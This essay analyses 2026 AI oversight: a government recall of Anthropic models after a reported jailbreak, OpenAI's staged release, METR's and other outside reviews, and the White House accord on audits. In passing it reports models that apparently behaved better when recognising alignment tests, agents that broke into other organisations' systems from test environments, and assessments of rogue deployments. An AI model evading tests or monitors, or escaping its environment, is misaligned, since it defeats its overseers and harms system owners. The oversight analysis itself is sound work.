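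Uncertainty about Fable 5's safeguards justifies the letter better than the Amazon report does. The model had been on sale for three days, and only its safeguards kept the public from using the strongest hacking model in the world. An official who learned of one flaw in them could reasonably fear that there were others, and could not wait for a full study while millions of people had access. Emergency powers exist for this kind of doubt, but an official who uses one should say what would resolve the doubt, and Lutnick did not do so in his letter.

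The department restored access in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Fortune (2026) reports that over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. According to Reddie (2026), Lutnick had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners", but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

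Anthropic first trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding makes it harder to see why the old safeguards justified a recall.

It is not known whether the government had secured its own systems by then. The timing is consistent with the official's explanation, because the executive order gave agencies until 2 July to act on their most urgent cyber defences. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that, when the first approvals came through, it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

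Besides the repair, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government research. A licensing statute might well require the first two from every developer. In this case, one company offered them while two of its main products depended on the goodwill of the department it was dealing with.

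### OpenAI's staged release

In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee writes that the big question after 12 June was whether the government was singling out Anthropic or had a new policy for the whole industry. The answer came within two weeks, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that it now handled models of that calibre this way.

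OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, sending customers' names to the government and getting feedback on them, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

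OpenAI's own rules allowed a wider release. The flagship version, Sol, had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the components of an attack, but it had not produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. The government applied a stricter, or at least different, standard, and OpenAI followed it.

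CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. A White House official disputed the description: "No such permission is required or granted." But *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reported that OpenAI had itself spoken of a green light from the government's leadership. Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

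| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed a licence requirement by letter | Asked for a limited release |
| When | Three days after general release | Before general release |
| Concern | A reported jailbreak | Cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos |
| Time without general access | 19 days | 13 days |
| Known changes | A new classifier, which also blocks more harmless requests | "Many changes", none of them specified |

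### Why a voluntary review became hard to refuse

Anthropic had turned down a request and then received an order. When OpenAI received its own request, Anthropic's models had been off the market for two weeks, and nobody outside the government knew when they would return. OpenAI had been working with officials before the June letter, so it might have agreed anyway, but it almost certainly considered what had happened to Anthropic.

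The compliance formula from the first section gives a rough idea of the pressure. Suppose that a day of delay before a launch costs as much as a day off the market afterwards. A company asked to wait 13 days does better to agree when

13 < p × D,

where p is the chance that the government answers a refusal with an order, and D is the number of days the order lasts. If D is 19, as it was for Fable 5, agreeing pays only when p is above 13 ÷ 19, or about 68%. But Lutnick had imposed the controls "until further notice". A company that feared 90 days off the market should agree when p is above 13 ÷ 90, or about 14%. Much of the threat's force came from its having no end date. The true cost of an order is also higher than the sum suggests, because a company that has to withdraw a product lets down customers who have already built on it.

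Officials have been fairly open about their leverage over developers. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The order itself requires nothing, as the White House says, but a developer that reads Kessler's answer will still conclude that it had better take part.

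Google appears to have drawn that conclusion. On 21 July it said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Fortune (2026).

### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August, the White House said it had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The Next Web reported that the framework was not classified, although the tests and the threshold for covered models were. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others.

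Fortune (2026) reported that week that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement and that the administration had no plans to publish it. The public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access to them. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the government to publish the framework, and that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. While the framework stays secret, the largest companies can prepare for its test and their small rivals cannot.

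Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The two sides then reached an agreement on the documents, but in early November the administration declined to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

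Some of this secrecy is justified. Developers could train their models to do well on a published test, or to hide an ability from it, and a detailed account of what a covered model can do might help an attacker. Neither risk is a reason for the government to hide how long a review lasts, how it chooses partners or how a company can object to a decision.

The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how the system has worked since August, because outsiders can't count the models reviewed, the delays or the changes officials asked for. China's internet regulator publishes the number of services it has registered, so in this respect its approval system is easier to study.

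### As a test of licensing

Supporters of licensing can find much to like in these events. No scaling policy had ever made a developer withdraw a model that it wanted to keep selling, and Lutnick's letter did so within hours. The letter also restricted use inside the company by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. GPT-5.6 shows that a government can delay a launch for testing and finish within two weeks, sooner than many opponents of licensing would have predicted.

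There is much less evidence that any of this made people safer. The only fix anyone has described blocked a technique that, based on the published evidence, gave attackers no new ability. OpenAI's changes may have been more valuable, but nobody has said what they were. The Hugging Face break-in involved Sol but began in an internal test, so a review of who may use a model after release could not have prevented it.

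A published test would have helped on 12 June. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would stop all new releases in the industry, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every attempt. Anthropic also pointed out that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four questions:

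- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what other tools already allow?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does an attacker need to use it?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first question and low on the second. Amazon or CAISI might have scored it differently, but they would have been using the same questions. Companies that sell models gain from a lenient scale, so they should not write the final version alone.

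Because there is no fixed list of models, a developer cannot work out in advance whether it needs approval, so the safe course is to stay close to officials and show them everything. That may help security, but the arrangement also rewards companies with good connections and gives a company a way to hurt a competitor by reporting a flaw in its product to the government. There is no sign that Amazon acted for this reason. Security researchers may also become slower to share a jailbreak if they think it could lead to a worldwide shutdown.

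### The charge of arbitrary power

Critics object mainly to the lack of rules. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result "a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, called it an informal licensing regime with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Roytburg and Nolan note that there are no published criteria and no appeal process, so a company the government turns away has little recourse. In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

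In his analysis for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner gives examples of what such a power would allow. A president could secretly name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. He could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival his family had invested in, or demand changes to what a model says about politics. Conner does not claim that any of this has happened, but he argues that nobody could tell if it did, which is fair as long as the framework and the list of partners stay secret.

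The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a contract dispute, so some observers suspected that the June letter was further punishment. The government soon restricted OpenAI too, despite having no such dispute with it, which counts against the simplest version of this suspicion. But it made a request of OpenAI rather than issuing an order as it had to Anthropic, possibly because Anthropic had already released its models and refused to pause. Officials have not published enough to rule out punishment as the reason for the different treatment.

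Conner, Anthropic and several members of Congress think the remedy is a statute. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner accepts that the move against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come close to this. Kessler disagrees, and told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

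A statute would fix several of the faults. It could require written reasons, set a deadline and give the developer a hearing. Lutnick could still have acted on a Friday night and met all of these requirements within a week or two. A statute would also give the power a stronger legal basis than an export rule that may not cover chatbots. This matters to people who favour strict control as much as to those who fear it, because a court could take the current power away. But a statute would not give officials better tests, and a careful process could still end in a recall over a trivial jailbreak. It would also do little to stop an official determined to favour a friend, except by forcing him to give a reason that a judge could examine.

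The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release, so American developers would lose one of their more experienced outside testers under such a ban.

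### Open-weight models

The government's actions in June all depended on the developer being able to switch the model off, which nobody can do with an open-weight model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

The most obvious time to intervene is before a developer publishes the weights. The government's legal position is stronger here than it was against Anthropic, because weights are the technology itself and giving them to a foreigner is probably a release under the export rules. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, so a letter that arrived three days after publication, as Lutnick's did for Fable 5, would probably be too late legally and certainly too late in practice. Officials would have to learn of the model beforehand, but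 open-source developers largely missed the preview of the framework. An order not to publish would also raise free speech questions that American courts have not settled.

The government has even less control over foreign models. Anthropic checked which other systems could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and Kimi K2.7 was one that could. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes the weights of its Kimi models. The Commerce Department had therefore blocked foreigners from using an American model partly because of a capability they could get from a Chinese one. The department can make such models harder to build by restricting exports of advanced chips, but this works slowly and doesn't affect models already released.

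Controls on access to American models might also slow foreign open-weight developers by making it harder to copy those models' abilities through distillation. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this with its models. Developers can publish the resulting models for anyone to download, so limiting who may query the strongest models could delay the spread of their abilities. But a laboratory can get around the limits by using accounts in other people's names, and banning all foreign users to stop a few of them would be excessive.

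## Outside reviews that developers have accepted

Some developers have let outsiders examine their unpublished evidence, although no law required it. METR, the non-profit that set out the idea of scaling policies in 2023, has done much of this work. Its reviews of Anthropic, each of which the company could have declined, are the best record of what an outsider can find and what a developer can keep from being published.

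### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

The first review was a pilot in October 2025, in which METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR received the unredacted report, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to determine that Claude Opus 4 was below its ASL-4 threshold for autonomy. It also received a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. That draft was probably the most useful item, because internal criticism lets a reviewer see which doubts the company left out of its report.

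In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main worry was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests and behaved better because of it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been on sale for weeks without a major incident, which is sensible evidence to use but is not available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

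Two months later, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, one of the regular reports the company now publishes under its RSP. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and answer options, and that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could fully replace researchers.

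METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. With only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. This matters because a company may use the same weak argument for its next model, when the conclusion might be false.

Anthropic changed its reports during both of these reviews, and METR wrote a second review each time to cover the changes. METR advises readers to use its original reviews, which are based on what Anthropic first submitted. This is a good practice, since a reader who saw only the corrected report would not know what the reviewer had found wrong with the first version.

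Anthropic made the larger change in August, when its next Risk Report addressed the possibility that METR said the company had missed. The report estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the private version included leading indicators, a kind of evidence METR had asked for in May. METR's advice probably helped, but Anthropic needed such an estimate anyway, because its own policy's threshold for automated research depends on the pace of progress.

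### The Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR also ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Each also provided unpublished information about what its models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which unpublished information METR could disclose.

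The public result, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months. It published the report in May, two months before OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. That incident began in a test, not in ordinary work inside the company, but METR was evidently worried about the right kind of event.

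The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Other terms were much more favourable to them:

- A company could leave without any public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information.
- It could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about itself.
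- METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

The most serious weakness is that a company that disliked its private report could withdraw without the public finding out. All four named companies stayed to the end, but a reader cannot tell whether another company took part and withdrew.

METR was unusually frank about the effect of needing the companies' cooperation. It said it contested redactions only when the case for doing so was fairly strong, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Customers and legislators would like such comparisons because they have to decide which companies to trust. A reader commented below METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."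 This seems right, at least while a company can refuse without consequences.

### The verdict of 5 November 2026

In the autumn, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the August report, which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. Unlike Anthropic, however, METR considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time."

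These two judgements are compatible because the threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Models can cause that doubling without being very dangerous themselves. The danger is that their successors will arrive before anyone is prepared for them.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors as the company's belief. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's own calculation gave 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative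 than "less than two".

In Anthropic's defence, "not yet" was its best guess, and it voluntarily showed METR the passage that made the public wording look overconfident. But the public version omitted the doubt that mattered most to anyone wondering whether the threshold had already been crossed, and that doubt might have stayed private without METR.

METR published a second document the same day, an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research by October. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3. This is wider than it looks. In Anthropic's own example, a normal year multiplies effective compute by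 9, so the growth in a year at each speed would be

9^1.3 ≈ 17, 9² = 81, and 9³ = 729.

Given so much uncertainty, METR could hardly have used a stronger word than "plausible" for July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), where she reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But she had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted text, and she was speaking for herself.

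### More access and more redactions

METR's access for this work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, figures on the computation used in each area and forecasts for a future model. Its researchers also explained the numbers in interviews. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not request or receive the unreleased models, so it checked Anthropic's records and could not run its own tests on those models.

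Anthropic had the right to redact any unpublished information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in the report that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

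Anthropic's earlier terms were stricter, though it used them less. For a September test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text. On 20 October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report. Their agreement let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but they state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. However, the review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal Risk Report. Anthropic redacted heavily only after METR had seen detailed data on how the company trains its models. Wider access gives reviewers better grounds for their conclusions, but it also shows them more of what the developer wants to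 keep secret.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it would help every rival, including the careless ones. But a company would also want to hide such evidence for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for getting the assessment at all. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements made in private. I think both are right about different uses of the report. A policymaker can act on a verdict they trust, but other scientists can't check it without the redacted evidence.

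The review was also slow, appearing 113 days after the date on which METR thought the threshold might already have been crossed. Under the old RSP, which tied safeguards to thresholds, such a delay could have left a model without the required safeguards for that long.

Five days after the review, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus that the threshold had been met. Anthropic must have seen METR's text before publication to redact it, so the review may have influenced the filing. But Anthropic cited its expectations for future models, and nothing published shows that METR changed the company's mind.

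### Reviewers inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic like that of its employees. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. The main argument for such access is that testing the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its models, and that a model may recognise that a final test is a test.

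In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described METR as the only evaluator with employee-like access. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators, but with less access and narrower rights to publish. METR's six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

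OpenAI took a more limited approach in November, when it announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own assignment.

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control, or that of their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A further assessment of monitoring is planned.
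- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

METR had already found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents in an earlier exercise.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate assignment for each assessor |
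| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce may not report results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether a redaction was justified | Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |
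| Payment | No fee for METR's September test of Mythos 5.1 | No fee for Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Duration | Continuing, but voluntary | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |

On paper, Anthropic's new terms are clearly better for the public. They also limit redactions to narrower categories than in METR's November assessment, where Anthropic could redact any unpublished information. It is less clear how much of the evidence removed from that assessment METR could have published under the new terms, because much of it may have concerned how Anthropic designs and trains its models.

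OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows OpenAI to ask an assessor to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a flaw that someone could exploit, and security researchers often agree to one. It is harder to justify when the report is merely embarrassing. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's terms do prevent OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

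The restriction on internal models may prove the most damaging. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but will publish results only on released models. If the internal model turned out to be the most deceptive one, the public would not learn this from Transluce. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions. The committee sits above the company's managers and could act on the findings, but it is part of OpenAI's parent organisation.

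Assessors also have less freedom to talk to OpenAI's employees. Apollo can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. It can publish what it learns in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

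OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, and a company official said they were getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". It has agreed with OpenAI to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise, and both judgements seem right.

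### Independence without authority

Money is the most familiar threat to an outside reviewer's independence, and experiments in other industries on who pays the auditor support this concern. In the agreements described here, METR and Transluce avoid the problem by taking no fee from the developer. Anthropic also says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

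Goodfire is a harder case because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but counting it as a check on OpenAI would be a mistake.

Personal relationships can also weaken a review. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant would generally have to withdraw from an audit of someone they had lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would often fail that standard. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's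 authority at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

The November review is fairly good evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. METR contradicted Anthropic's public account of a sensitive threshold two weeks before the largest share sale in history. A reviewer protecting its friends would have softened its finding or waited. But the review does not resolve the point about authority, because Anthropic chose to allow it and could decline the next one. The RSP requires an outside review in some cases, but Anthropic's board can change that rule.

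The reviewers also lack a common standard to apply. Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" developers is premature because companies do not make structured safety claims that an auditor could verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. Transluce will report on its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This will help readers compare how much freedom reviewers had, but not decide how much risk is acceptable.

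A company with something to hide can also refuse outside review. None of the arrangements described here obliges xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or a new developer to admit reviewers. In Europe, signatories to the code of practice generally have to arrange an external evaluation of a model with systemic risk, but they can avoid it under certain conditions.

An unfavourable verdict also has no automatic consequence. In the compliance formula, a well-conducted review raises p, the chance that someone discovers a problem, but leaves the penalty F at zero. METR's finding did not stop Anthropic from training or selling a model. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern among researchers and led to calls for new rules on AI systems that build their own successors, so it may eventually have an effect through legislation.

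Congress already has the power to subpoena Anthropic. The writer Kelsey Piper has proposed that it do so, and Mowshowitz supports the proposal and wants legislators to see the full report. They could then read the evidence that METR was unable to print, and Anthropic would not have to give it to competitors.

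## The White House accord and proposals for compulsory audits

Anthropic and OpenAI each negotiated their own terms with outside reviewers. On 29 September 2026, they and four other companies jointly promised President Trump that they would, among other things, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. The promise is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind. The accord is voluntary, so the outside reviews it provides for are not mandatory. Several state legislators had already proposed bills to make audits compulsory, and those bills cover much that the accord leaves out.

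### Who signed, and what they promised

The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord with Trump on behalf of their companies, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed the text, but neither company signed (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). This is a little surprising, since both had signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice.

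Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. He circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code, saying it created legal uncertainty. The accord has almost no legal content, so it creates very little such uncertainty.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the wording of the four commitments. Each company will:

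1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls work;
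4. designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first commitment covers models that are still in training, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the wording about hacking to a series of disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

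However, the accord has no capability thresholds, and none of its signatories promised to hold back a model. Under the third commitment, the auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A company could design a monitor to read one in every hundred actions that its agents take, and it would pass if the monitor read exactly that many, even if the danger lay in the other ninety-nine.

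The words "or evaluator" let a company use a research group such as METR instead of an audit firm. Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced arrangements of this kind by mid-November, so they may already have done most of what the third commitment requires. Nvidia and xAI probably have more to do to meet it.

The board committee is only as independent as the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who would sit on the committee.

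### Nobody to enforce it

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing the commitments. The same day, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have given a federal board early access to new models. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

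Trump also suggested that about ten people would oversee the whole effort. He then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). That would at least produce a common standard, though the companies would be writing their own rules.

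A signatory that ignored the accord would still take some risk. It would embarrass a president whose officials had already forced one company to withdraw two models, and those officials might be less patient the next time it needed something from them. But this pressure depends on which companies officials favour, so they could use it against a company with an excellent auditor or spare one that had none. Ordinary consumer protection law might also apply if a company falsely told the public that it had met its commitments, since California is already suing OpenAI under such a law.

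### The dates set on 3 December

The accord contained no dates, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House's statement.

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
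| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The roadmaps are to cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The board review is the weakest commitment, because the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim" to hold it, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

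The schedule is tight for any company that had not begun looking for an auditor. A company that started on 4 December would have 19 business days, excluding Christmas Day, to find one, agree the terms and sign. The EU's code gives 20 business days as an example of how long a public call for evaluators should stay open, before any negotiation begins. The companies had, however, known since September that they would need an auditor.

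The order of the deadlines is a bigger problem. A company hires its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for its controls, so the auditor may start with no standards to audit against. The auditor could help write them, but would then be judging its own work.

Most of what makes an audit an audit is still undefined:

- **The standard.** The companies will have "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each writes its own. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.
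- **The auditor.** In Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the head of an assessment firm objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.
- **The timing.** The December deadline is for hiring an auditor. There is no date by which the auditor must finish, and no rule about how often to repeat the work.
- **Publication.** The auditor reports to the board committee. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but none of them promised to let the public read the result.

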